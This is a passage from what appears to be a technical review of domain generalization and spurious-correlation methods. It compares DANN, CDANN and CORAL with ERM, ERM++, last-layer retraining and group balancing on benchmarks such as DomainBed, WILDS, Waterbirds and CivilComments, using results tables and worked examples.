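| Accuracy on the hidden domain | 89.2% | 89.2% | 91.7% | 89.2% | 84.1% | 16.1% |

A small weight on feature matching improved accuracy, but a large weight reduced it almost to the 14% expected from guessing among seven classes. The differences between domains kept shrinking as the weight rose, and were by far the smallest at the highest weight, where the network was little better than guessing. How closely a network matches features across domains therefore does not predict its accuracy on a new domain.

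The number of training domains also matters. Nguyen and colleagues built a version of MNIST whose domains differ in both rotation and the strength of a colour cue, and trained CORAL on 3 to 17 domains while keeping the total number of images fixed. In the test domain, colour carried no information. Accuracy was about 51% with three training domains, so the extra domains were needed to separate shape from colour. With the weakest penalty, accuracy peaked at 72.0% with nine domains and fell to 69.4% with 17. With the strongest, it peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8%. They explain the decline by noting that each added domain further constrains the features, which can only reduce the information about the label that a perfectly invariant representation keeps. The experiment supports weak matching over strong matching, but it had no ERM baseline, so it doesn't show whether either is better than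 no matching.

### Field data with unlabelled examples

DomainBed gives DANN no data from the test domain, but real projects often have some. A new hospital can supply tissue images long before a pathologist labels them. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) introduces WILDS 2.0, a benchmark for this situation. It adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets from real applications, using only data that a user could realistically obtain.

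| Dataset and task | Domains | Labelled examples | Unlabelled examples from test domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camelyon17: find tumours in tissue images | Hospitals | 455,954 | 600,030 |
| FMoW: classify land use in satellite images | Regions and years | 141,696 | 173,208 |
| PovertyMap: estimate wealth from satellite images | Countries, urban or rural | 19,669 | 55,275 |
| GlobalWheat: locate wheat heads in photographs | Places and times | 6,515 | 8,997 |
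| iWildCam: identify animals | Camera traps | 203,029 | None |
| Amazon: judge the sentiment of reviews | Reviewers | 539,502 | 268,761 |
| CivilComments: detect toxic comments | Demographic groups mentioned | 448,000 | None |
| OGB-MolPCBA: predict the activity of molecules | Molecular structures | 437,929 | 517,048 |

The unlabelled iWildCam data are 819,120 images from 3,215 cameras that are in neither the training nor the test set. A method can use these images to learn how cameras differ in general, but not to match the features of the test cameras. CivilComments similarly has about 1.55 million extra unlabelled comments. The labelled examples in the table include the validation and test examples. Settings are chosen on labelled validation domains that are separate from the test domains, which is closer to what a user could do than choosing them on the test domains.

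Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with three families of methods that use unlabelled data. The first, which includes DANN and CORAL, aims to learn invariant features. The second trains on predicted labels for the unlabelled data, and the third uses that data to pretrain the network. Many of these methods failed to beat ERM despite having far more data. The only clear successes were on Camelyon17 and FMoW, and they came from Noisy Student and SwAV, neither of which is designed to hide the domain. Noisy Student trains on its own predicted labels for altered images, and SwAV pretrains the network to give similar features to altered versions of the same image.

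The Camelyon17 result counts heavily against DANN as a practical tool. DANN had 600,030 unlabelled images from the hospital it was tested on, so a shortage of target data cannot explain its poor result, as it might in Kim and colleagues' version of Waterbirds, which had 56 target images. The Camelyon17 images were also useful, since other methods improved by using them.

All three families of methods had done well in earlier research on shifts such as photographs to sketches or one style of digit image to another. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that success on one type of shift does not guarantee success on another. One relevant difference is that class proportions often vary between domains in field data. When they do, matching the overall feature distributions forces errors.

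Matching within classes avoids that problem, and iWildCam provides some encouraging evidence for it. Nguyen and colleagues trained their selective method on data from 243 camera locations with 182 species and compared it with two other mixture-of-experts networks. They scored each network by macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms and weights every species equally.

| Macro F1 | New cameras | Cameras seen in training |
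| --- | --- | --- |
| GMoE, no matching | 26.7 | 47.3 |
| OMoE, no matching | 28.0 | 47.3 |
| Selective matching within classes | 33.2 | 51.1 |

The selective method scored 6.5 points higher than GMoE on new cameras and 3.9 points higher on familiar ones, so more than half of its gain on new cameras was a general improvement in recognizing animals. The drop from familiar to new cameras shrank only from 20.6 points to 18.0. The comparison included neither plain ERM nor CDANN, and used smaller images than the usual WILDS setup.

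### How much the benchmarks can settle

DomainBed contains very little correlation shift, the problem that invariant features are meant to solve. Ye and colleagues estimate it at zero in PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who introduced DomainBed, note that outside Colored MNIST, the domain probably doesn't affect which label is right for an image. In such data, the features that work best on the training domains tend to work best on other domains too, so a method that gives up training accuracy for stability has little to gain.

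On the five datasets of natural images and drawings, choosing settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains gave better results on the hidden domain than choosing them by leave-one-domain-out validation.

| Average over five datasets | ERM | DANN | CDANN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out training data | 63.8% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| Leaving one domain out | 62.9% | 62.1% | 59.9% |

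The benchmark averages are therefore good evidence that DANN and CDANN seldom help with new visual styles and cameras, but weak evidence about spurious features. Even so, the objection is no real defence of DANN, because new visual styles are close to what its original experiments tested, and it did no better than ERM on Colored MNIST, the one dataset in DomainBed with a strong spurious feature.

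Because the network was pretrained on ImageNet, the hidden domains may not be new to it. ERM scored 97.8% on the photographs in PACS and 97.6% on those in Caltech101 without training on either. ImageNet contains many photographs of similar objects, so much of that accuracy may come from pretraining. Scores this high leave little room for any method to improve. DANN and CDANN start from the same pretrained network, however, so they benefit from it too.

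DANN and CDANN showed no clear advantage over ERM even in the domains least like ImageNet, where pretraining should be least able to hide a benefit from invariant features. On PACS sketches, ERM scored 79.1%, DANN 75.2% and CDANN 71.8%. These were the adversarial methods' largest gaps behind ERM on any PACS style, though the margins of error were about three points for DANN and four for CDANN. On DomainNet's quick line drawings, ERM scored 12.8%, DANN 11.9% and CDANN 12.9%. Rotated MNIST involves no pretraining, and even at its two hardest angles, where ERM scored 95.6% and 96.7%, neither adversarial method was ahead by more than half a point. So although pretraining weakens the claim that these benchmarks measure performance on unseen domains, it does little to change the comparison with ERM.

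A tie would also mean little if no method could have done better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why a network trained on photographs should be able to classify cartoons, and point out that a real user would label some cartoons. The highest possible accuracy on these datasets is unknown, but ERM had not reached it. On Terra Incognita, test-domain selection raised ERM's score from 47.2% to 52.7% using networks from the same kind of search. Changing the network can raise accuracy even more. One of Chen and Seghouane's own methods averaged 69.2% over four datasets with ResNet-50 and 77.2% with a larger and newer pretrained network.

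The equal search budget is a better argument in DANN's favour. DomainBed gave every method 20 random combinations of settings, but ERM has only four settings to choose and DANN has at least six more, including λ and the discriminator's learning rate, so 20 draws explore DANN's options much less thoroughly. Half of the draws for λ also exceed 1, the highest value in Ganin and colleagues' schedule. The budget is fair to a user with limited computing time, who has to tune the extra settings within it, but it may understate how well DANN performs with careful tuning. The small deficits in DomainBed may well be due to tuning, and CDANN's near-tie with ERM in Chen and Seghouane's rerun supports this. However, a consistent advantage over ERM has so far appeared only on VLCS.

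## Measurements inside trained networks

DANN and CDANN could fail to beat ERM because training doesn't produce invariant features, or because those features don't improve accuracy on a new domain. Measuring that accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers also measure how much information about the domain remains in a trained network's features.

### Probing frozen features

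The discriminator's accuracy is a poor measure of invariance because the extractor was trained against that particular discriminator. Researchers usually test invariance by training a new classifier, called a probe.

1. Finish training and freeze the extractor.
2. Compute the features of many examples and train the probe to predict their domain.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on other examples and compare it with chance.

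If the probe does reliably better than chance, the features are not marginally invariant. Running the probe within each class tests class-conditional invariance.

A probe that performs no better than chance doesn't prove that the features lack information about the domain, since a stronger probe might find it. *HypCBC* (2026) compared a linear probe with a small neural network on features of medical images. The neural network found hardly any more domain information than the linear probe in skin photographs and tissue images, but noticeably more in retina images, which came from several kinds of device.

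Measures that don't learn from domain labels can miss domain information entirely. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) examined networks for skin-lesion images, including one trained with gradient reversal. On that network's features, two linear probes distinguished two image collections with a score of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A random forest, which can use nonlinear patterns, scored 0.81. Eight scores computed without domain labels, five of them based on distances, averaged about 0.41.

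### What adversarial training leaves behind

The best-known probing experiment comes from fairness research. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tried to hide the race, gender or age of a tweet's author, using dialect as a proxy for race. They trained a recurrent network on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The labels and attributes were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50%. The probe had the same architecture as the discriminator and trained on the same tweets.

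| Task and hidden attribute | Probe accuracy, ordinary training | Probe accuracy, adversarial training | Share of the excess over 50% removed | Change in task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% | −2.7 points |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% | +0.3 points |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% | −1.9 points |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% | −2.2 points |

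In all four cases the discriminator's accuracy had fallen to about 50%, which suggested complete success. Overfitting doesn't explain the difference, because probes also recovered the attributes from the tweets used in adversarial training. Rare words may be part of the cause. The tweets whose author's race the probes consistently identified contained rarer words, which training had few chances to adjust.

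Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five discriminators lowered the probe's accuracy on the sentiment and race pair from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the task. Raising λ to 5 reduced sentiment accuracy to 50%. Elazar and Goldberg also built an unbalanced version in which race agreed with sentiment in 80% of the training tweets. On this version, one discriminator of the standard size lowered the probe's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%, while wider discriminators lowered it only to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

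These networks did not reach invariance. However, the experiment did not change the domain at test time, so it does not show whether the remaining information did any harm.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, trained models on texts from two sources, with one label making up 80% of the texts from one source and 20% of those from the other, and reversed these proportions at test. ERM, DANN and CDANN each averaged between 56% and 58% worst-group accuracy over three tasks.

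On one task, finding mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes, DANN's worst-group accuracy was 85%. This is too high for invariant features, because exact marginal invariance limits worst-group accuracy to 62.5% with these proportions, by the formula 1/(2r) from the worked calculation. At 85%, a discriminator could identify the source of a training text at least 68% of the time from the predicted labels alone. DANN therefore matched ERM here without coming close to invariance. The selection rule probably contributed, because Tan and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy, which favours weak enforcement of invariance.

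### How hiding an attribute can create reliance on it

A discriminator can also fail completely while the label classifier still depends on the attribute. Suppose the training data contain four kinds of example in equal numbers.

| Label | Attribute | Task feature | Task feature + attribute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

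The sign of the task feature predicts every label correctly without using the attribute. But the attribute can be inferred from the task feature's exact value, so DANN penalizes the feature. The sum in the last column also predicts every label correctly and contains no information about the attribute, so DANN favors it. CDANN does too, because the sum is constant within each class. But for a new example with label 1, attribute −1 and a task feature of 0.5, the sum is −0.5, and the classifier gets the label wrong. The task feature alone would have given the right answer.

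*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves a related result for linear classifiers on top of a frozen network. Under certain conditions, features that depend on the attribute score better on the adversarial objective than features that don't, even though the discriminator is equally accurate on both. For this to happen, the label and the attribute need to agree only on the examples closest to the decision boundary, as in the first and last rows of the table.

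They also tested this on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, while varying how often label and attribute agreed. One task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, with negation words such as "never" as the spurious attribute. They measured reliance on the attribute with a spuriousness score:

score = | 1 − accuracy on the minority groups / a clean classifier's accuracy on them |.

The minority groups are the combinations in which the label and attribute don't match. The clean classifier is trained on data where the attribute never varies. If the clean classifier gets 80% of the minority-group examples right and the tested one gets 60%, the score is 0.25.

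Adversarial training lowered the score on the contradiction task but left it well above zero. The method did not significantly improve on ERM on two Twitter tasks and a synthetic one. In another test, Kumar and colleagues started from a clean classifier for the contradiction task, and adversarial training made it rely on negation words from the seventh iteration onward.

Null-space projection, a related method, damaged the task feature itself. It trains a linear probe for the attribute, removes from the features the direction the probe uses, and repeats. When label and attribute are correlated, the probe partly uses the task feature, so the projection removes some of that feature too. The method eventually reduced the accuracy of clean classifiers, which needed no correction, to 50% on the synthetic task. It did the same on the contradiction task whenever label and attribute were correlated.

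A probe's accuracy at predicting the attribute is also hard to interpret when the label and attribute are correlated, because even a feature that carries only task information keeps it above chance. On the contradiction task, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the level that such a feature would allow, even though the classifier still used the attribute. A probe can also recover information that the label classifier ignores. Probing therefore tests whether the features are invariant, and a separate test, such as accuracy on the minority groups, is needed to show whether the classifier relies on the attribute.

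### Four sources of error on a new domain

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, divide a network's error on new domains into four parts. They train new classifiers on the frozen features, using labels from the new domains, and compare four error rates:

- **A:** the network's error on the training domains.
- **B:** the error on the new domains of a classifier trained only on their features.
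- **C:** the error on the new domains of a single classifier trained on the features of all domains.
- **D:** the network's actual error on the new domains.

The last column of the table shows the result for a network where A, B, C and D are 2%, 10%, 25% and 40%.

| Part of the error | Calculation | What has gone wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training set underfitting | A | The network hasn't learned the training data | 2 points |
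| Test set inseparability | B − A | The features don't separate the classes in the new domains | 8 points |
| Training–test misalignment | C − B | The features separate the classes, but differently in different domains | 15 points |
| Classifier non-invariance | D − C | One classifier would work everywhere, but training didn't find it | 15 points |

They also measure invariance by training linear probes to predict the domain and scoring them by accuracy minus chance. One probe distinguishes between the training domains, a second adds the new domains, and a third does this within each class. Linear probes miss some information, but the label classifier is also linear, so the probes cover the information it could use.

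The experiments compared seven methods, including ERM and DANN, on two datasets. One was a version of Colored MNIST in which every digit has a new random colour in each domain. The other was Camelyon17, which has similar proportions of tumour and normal images at every hospital, so label shift can't explain the errors. The analysis used a validation domain excluded from training.

On Colored MNIST, every method made the training domains hard to tell apart, as did ERM without any penalty, but this invariance usually did not extend to the new domain, which remained easy to distinguish. The classes were separable in every domain, so nearly all of the error, which usually exceeded 80%, came from misalignment or from the classifier.

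The exception was ERM with a direct penalty on dependence between features and domain. With the right penalty weight, it reached invariance across all the domains, and its test error fell to 9%, the same as its training error. Galstyan and colleagues did not test CDANN, but this method is the closest substitute because its penalty was designed to apply within classes. Its success suggests that CDANN's goal can be right even when adversarial training doesn't achieve it.

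Camelyon17 showed the opposite pattern. The new hospital was hardly easier to distinguish than the training hospitals, so invariance extended to it. But among the networks that performed well, the largest part of the error was inseparability, meaning the features no longer separated tumours from normal tissue well at the new hospital. Across networks, invariance had no correlation with accuracy there. This supports the second explanation, that training achieves invariance but invariance doesn't help.

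The evidence about DANN is less detailed. The paper describes these patterns for all the methods but shows a breakdown for DANN on only one dataset, and the text and the caption name different datasets.

Galstyan and colleagues then tried features that were not trained to be invariant across hospitals. They froze a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only a linear classifier on the Camelyon17 images. These features made it easy to tell which hospital an image came from.

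| Error on Camelyon17 | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM, whole network trained from scratch | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| ERM, frozen pretrained features | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| The same, without weight decay | 9.7% | 7.0% |

This shows that a network can do well at a new hospital without invariant features. The network trained from scratch had higher error, but invariance may not be the cause, since that network also had a different architecture and no pretraining. The paper does not settle whether invariance was the cause.

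### Stronger matching and longer training

In their PACS experiment, Nguyen and colleagues varied the weight of a class-conditional penalty, without a discriminator, and also used a probe to identify which of three training domains an image came from. The probe's accuracy was 93.4% with no penalty and 89.5% at the weight that gave the best accuracy on the hidden domain. It fell to 34.6%, close to the one third expected by chance, only at the highest weight. By then the features carried almost no information of any kind, and the network could no longer recognize the objects.

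The same experiment shows why the training penalty is a poor measure of invariance. The smallest weight cut the distance between the domains' features by about half, but the probe's accuracy dropped by less than one point.

Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that more training can lower DANN's target accuracy. They tracked accuracy during training on four transfers between MNIST, USPS and SVHN, using a small network with two convolutional layers and images reduced to 16 by 16 greyscale pixels. Target accuracy rose quickly for less than ten iterations, then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving. They saw similar curves with larger networks on artificially unbalanced data.

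Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to differences in class proportions, since their lower bound implies that matching the features forces errors when those proportions differ. This is plausible, but the curves don't measure invariance, so they can't show that the features became more closely matched as accuracy fell. Overfitting to the source could produce the same pattern, and in Ganin and colleagues' experiments the late fall was larger with the discriminator off. Running a probe at each point on the curve, with and without the discriminator, would help separate the two causes. Whatever the cause, a user without target labels can't tell when target accuracy has peaked.

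### Unstable training and its remedies

Gradient reversal works badly when the discriminator is too strong. If the discriminator assigns probability p to an example's true domain, the extractor's training signal is proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.75 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999, so a discriminator that separates the domains perfectly gives the extractor almost no training signal. A weak discriminator gives a larger signal but misses many differences between domains.

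The two networks can also cycle instead of converging. Let a be the gap between the domains' average features and v the discriminator's weight on that feature. Near chance, the discriminator's loss falls roughly in proportion to a × v, so at each step the discriminator adds a multiple of a to v, while the extractor subtracts a multiple of v from a. If a starts at 1, v starts at 0, and both multiples are 0.1, the gap closes after 16 steps. But v has grown to about 1.08 by then, so the extractor keeps reducing a. After 32 steps the gap is −1.17, wider than at the start. The curvature of a real loss can dampen this cycle, but if training stops at the wrong moment, a newly trained probe can still separate the domains.

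These problems make λ hard to set, and a labelled validation domain may not solve this. On Colored MNIST, Galstyan and colleagues found that the correlation between accuracy on the validation domain and on the test domain was 0.31 for DANN, compared with 0.98 for the method with the direct penalty.

One remedy is a gradient penalty, which penalizes the discriminator when small changes in the features cause large changes in its output. DomainBed's version of DANN includes such a penalty as one of its settings, but it still did not beat ERM on average. DomainBed's results do not show how DANN would have done without the penalty.

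Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, instead change how the network minimizes the label loss and leave the domain loss as it was. They look for a flat minimum, where small changes to the network's weights hardly affect the label loss. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises this loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights.

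Smoothing the domain loss makes training worse. On one Office-Home transfer, from artworks to clip art, CDAN's accuracy was 54.3% with ordinary training and 55.7% with a smoothed label loss. Smoothing only the domain loss reduced accuracy to 51.0%, because it made the discriminator worse at telling the domains apart. Smoothing both losses gave 54.9%.

| Average target accuracy | Office-Home, ResNet-50 | Office-Home, ViT | VisDA, ResNet-101 | VisDA, ViT |
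| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDAN | 68.4% | 79.3% | 80.6% | 79.6% |
| CDAN, smoothed label loss | 69.5% | 82.4% | 82.1% | 84.5% |

The gains were larger with ViT, a vision transformer, than with the ResNets. DANN improved too, by an average of 1.9 points on four DomainNet transfers with ResNet-50, and on four Office-Home transfers by about 1 point with ResNet-50 and 3.3 with ViT. Other ways of smoothing did less. On four Office-Home transfers, the new procedure gained 1.8 points over ordinary CDAN, while four alternatives ranged from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 0.6. (The paper prints a gain of 2.4 points, but its baseline accuracies average 59.8%, not the 59.2% it lists.)

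Small choices in the discriminator's design can affect accuracy more than smoothing does. Rangwani and colleagues obtained 68.4% on Office-Home with ordinary CDAN, compared with 63.8% in Long and colleagues' original paper, and attribute the difference to a normalization layer in the discriminator. This difference is about four times the 1.1 points that smoothing added with the same network.

The smoothing experiments suggest another reason why target accuracy can fall late in training. On a transfer from infographics to clip art, the label loss became more sharply curved as ordinary adversarial training continued, and accuracy dropped. With smoothing, the curvature stayed low and accuracy did not drop. However, the experiments include no probe of the final features and no network trained with smoothing but without a discriminator, so the gains could come from better matching of the domains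 or simply from a better label classifier.

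## What the simpler methods do differently

DANN and CDANN change a network's features to remove a spurious cue. Simpler methods mostly keep every feature that predicts the label, and instead change the network's starting weights, the way its last layer combines the features, the mix of training examples, or the information given with each input. Keeping the features makes mistakes easier to correct. For example, if a network has learned both colour and shape on Colored MNIST, a new classifier can learn to ignore colour, but no classifier can recover shape if a strong DANN penalty has removed it.

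### Tuning ERM and protecting pretrained features

Most networks on DomainBed are pretrained, and *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) argues that ordinary training can undo the benefits of pretraining. For example, if a network pretrained on photographs is trained on sketches and then tested on photographs, its original features may suit the test images better than its new ones.

ERM++ minimizes the same average loss as ERM but uses a more careful training procedure. With all its components, it averages 68.9% on the hidden domains of five DomainBed datasets. The last column shows the average when each main component is removed.

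| Component | How it works | Accuracy without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight averaging | Uses the average of the network's weights over the whole of training, instead of the final weights | 65.9% |
| Better starting weights | Starts from AugMix, a network pretrained to give similar predictions for altered copies of an image | 67.6% |
| All labelled data | Sets the training length using held-out images, then retrains with those images included | 67.7% |
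| Automatic training length | Trains until held-out accuracy stops improving, instead of for a fixed number of steps | 68.4% |
| Warm start | Trains the new last layer alone for several hundred steps before training the rest | 68.7% |

Weight averaging matters most. The average includes weights from early in training, so it stays closer to the pretrained network. Averaging also works somewhat like combining the predictions of many networks. The warm start protects the pretrained layers from the large, noisy gradients that a randomly initialized last layer produces.

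The next table compares ERM++ with other methods, all using ResNet-50. SWAD is an earlier way of averaging weights.

| | OfficeHome | PACS | DomainNet | Terra Incognita | VLCS | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 67.6% | 84.2% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 77.3% | 64.2% |
| DANN | 65.9% | 83.6% | 38.3% | 46.7% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| CORAL | 68.7% | 86.2% | 41.5% | 47.6% | 78.8% | 64.5% |
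| ERM with SWAD | 70.6% | 88.1% | 46.5% | 50.0% | 79.1% | 66.9% |
| CORAL with SWAD | 71.3% | 88.3% | 46.8% | 51.0% | 78.9% | 67.3% |
| ERM++ | 74.7% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 78.0% | 68.9% |

ERM++ gains 4.7 points over ERM. The abstract's figure of over 5% is correct only as a relative gain. ERM++ leads DANN by 6.3 points, but DANN was trained without the same improvements, so this gap doesn't measure the harm done by the discriminator. The SWAD rows allow a fairer comparison. Averaging the weights with SWAD adds 2.7 points to ERM, while CORAL's feature matching adds 0.3 points without SWAD and 0.4 with it. VLCS is again an exception, since DANN beats even ERM++ on it.

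A pretrained network with higher ImageNet accuracy is not always a better starting point. Training from a ResNet-50 with 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet gave an average accuracy of 62.3% on the hidden domains, while training from a network pretrained with AugMix, which had 79.0% on ImageNet, gave 68.4%.

Pretraining helps partly because the pretraining data contains images similar to those in the benchmarks. Teterwak and colleagues searched for the benchmarks' images in LAION-400M, a large web collection that resembles the data used to train models such as CLIP. In samples of 200 images per dataset, they found near-duplicates of 9% of the PACS images, 8% of the OfficeHome images and 7.5% of the DomainNet images. They found none for Terra Incognita or for FMoW, a dataset of satellite images. CLIP scored 96.1% on PACS without further training, and ERM++ raised this only to 96.2%. ERM++ raised CLIP's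 accuracy much more on Terra Incognita, from 23.1% to 59.5%, and on FMoW, from 19.7% to 48.2%.

### Retraining only the last layer

The ERM++ results don't show what happens when the training data contain a strong spurious cue. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that ERM often learns the stable feature as well as the spurious one, but its last layer gives the spurious one too much weight. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), corrects this by retraining only that layer.

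1. Train a network on all the training data with ERM.
2. Freeze the features and discard the last layer.
3. Take held-out data with group labels. Keep the smallest group whole and cut the others to the same size.
4. Train a new last layer on this balanced set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced sets, and average the resulting weights.

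Colored MNIST shows why this can work. Suppose the features record colour and shape exactly, each as +1 if it indicates class 1 and −1 if it indicates class 0. On the pooled training data, the best last layer predicts class 1 when this score is positive:

score = 1.73 × colour + 1.10 × shape.

The weights are the log odds, which are ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for colour and ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for shape. Colour has the larger weight, so it decides every prediction, and accuracy on the reversed domain is 10%. In a balanced set, half the images of each class are red and half are green, so colour doesn't help to predict the label and its best weight is 0. The weight of shape stays at 1.10. Accuracy on the reversed domain rises to 75%, although the features are the same.

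To test whether real networks also learn the stable feature, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. A second network, trained only on birds with their usual backgrounds, scored 38.4% on the worst group with the original test backgrounds and 94% with grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained entirely on grey backgrounds. The second network could recognize the birds, but misleading backgrounds often led it to the wrong answer.

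ImageNet pretraining may have supplied the bird features. The tests on Dominoes avoid this problem because they used no pretraining. Each Dominoes picture has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half, which is the spurious cue, and a harder image in its bottom half, which determines the label. When the cue matched the label in every training picture, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new classifier could still recover the right class from the frozen features when the bottom image was another digit or a piece of clothing. It did much worse with cars and trucks, which are far harder to learn than a 0 or a 1.

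The main comparison adds two text datasets, CivilComments from WILDS and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and negation words are again the spurious cue.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
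| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

DFR performs nearly as well as GroupDRO, which requires group labels for the entire training set. On data with the same mix of groups as the training set, DFR's average accuracy was 0.7 to 4.9 points lower than ERM's, because the spurious cues help on such data. DFR's gains are evidence against the premise behind DANN, since DFR leaves the features unchanged.

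### Entangled cues

A new last layer can only reweight existing features, so it helps only if those features keep the two cues at least partly separate. Chew and Wang (2026) found in *Deep Attention Reweighting* that a common averaging step in image networks mixes the cues. The convolutional layers produce a grid of values for each feature, one value per region of the image, and the network then averages over the grid. Suppose the grid has two regions, one for the bird and one for the background. A feature equals 1 in the bird's region if it is a waterbird, 1 in the background region if there is water, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.5 for both a waterbird on land and a landbird on water. If this were the only feature, no last layer could tell the two images apart, even though their grids differ.

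Chew and Wang measured the mixing on Dominoes pictures by swapping one half of a picture at a time:

reliance on the stable half = change in output from swapping that half / sum of the changes from swapping each half.

If swapping the stable half changes the output by 3 units and swapping the spurious half changes it by 1, the reliance on the stable half is 75%. This reliance was 69.9% for ERM and 81.6% for DFR, compared with 95.6% for a network trained without the spurious correlation. The paper's own method, DAR, replaces the plain average with a weighted one, using weights learned from the balanced set to emphasize certain regions in each image. Its reliance on the stable half was 95.2%.

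They then trained ResNet-18 from scratch on six datasets and measured accuracy on the examples where the spurious correlation fails. Spawrious and Spuco-Animals contain images of animals on misleading backgrounds, and UrbanCars contains images of cars with several misleading cues.

| Accuracy on the exceptions | Dominoes | Spawrious | Waterbirds | Spuco-Animals | CelebA | UrbanCars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
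| ERM | 67.5% | 89.2% | 67.4% | 39.8% | 90.8% | 73.0% |
| GroupDRO | 78.9% | 95.0% | 76.7% | 65.3% | 95.0% | 82.2% |
| DFR | 75.6% | 94.6% | 73.3% | 63.2% | 96.2% | 87.1% |
| DAR | 79.0% | 98.6% | 74.6% | 67.1% | 97.4% | 89.7% |

DAR beat DFR by 1.2 to 4.0 points on every dataset except Colored MNIST, where it did no better. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels there, so no choice of regions can separate them.

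DFR's 73.3% on Waterbirds is far below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues report. The two studies define the score slightly differently, but Kirichenko and colleagues also used a larger, pretrained network, which probably explains much of the gap. Retraining the last layer works only as well as the features allow. Kirichenko and colleagues met the same limit when they tried to make an ImageNet network rely on shape instead of texture. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

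### Balancing the training data

Another approach is to balance the groups while training the whole network. Subsampling discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws from each group equally often. Either way, the attribute no longer predicts the label in the data the network trains on. This avoids the limit on accuracy that DANN faces when the attribute is the domain label.

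In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested each method with 50 random combinations of settings on the same four datasets. They also tested balancing only the classes, which requires no attribute labels.

| Worst-group accuracy | Attribute labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
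| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group subsampling did well with very little data. The smallest group in CelebA has 1,387 images, so the balanced set has only 5,548 of the original 162,770 images, about 3%. Training was also about seven times faster than with GroupDRO. However, the networks were pretrained, so they didn't have to learn to recognize faces or birds from the small balanced sets alone.

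ERM scores much higher in this table than in earlier work. On Waterbirds it reached 85.5%, compared with 60.0% in the original experiments with that dataset. Idrissi and colleagues chose settings and stopping times by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires attribute labels for that data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, ERM lost 15.6 points on average over the four datasets. Attribute labels in the training data help less, since group subsampling, which uses them, beats ERM by only 5.3 points.

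GroupDRO changes the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. Sagawa and colleagues minimize

max over groups of the average loss in that group.

The algorithm multiplies each group's weight by e^(step size × the group's loss), then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With a step size of 1, their new weights are 0.31 and 0.69, so the second group has more influence on training.

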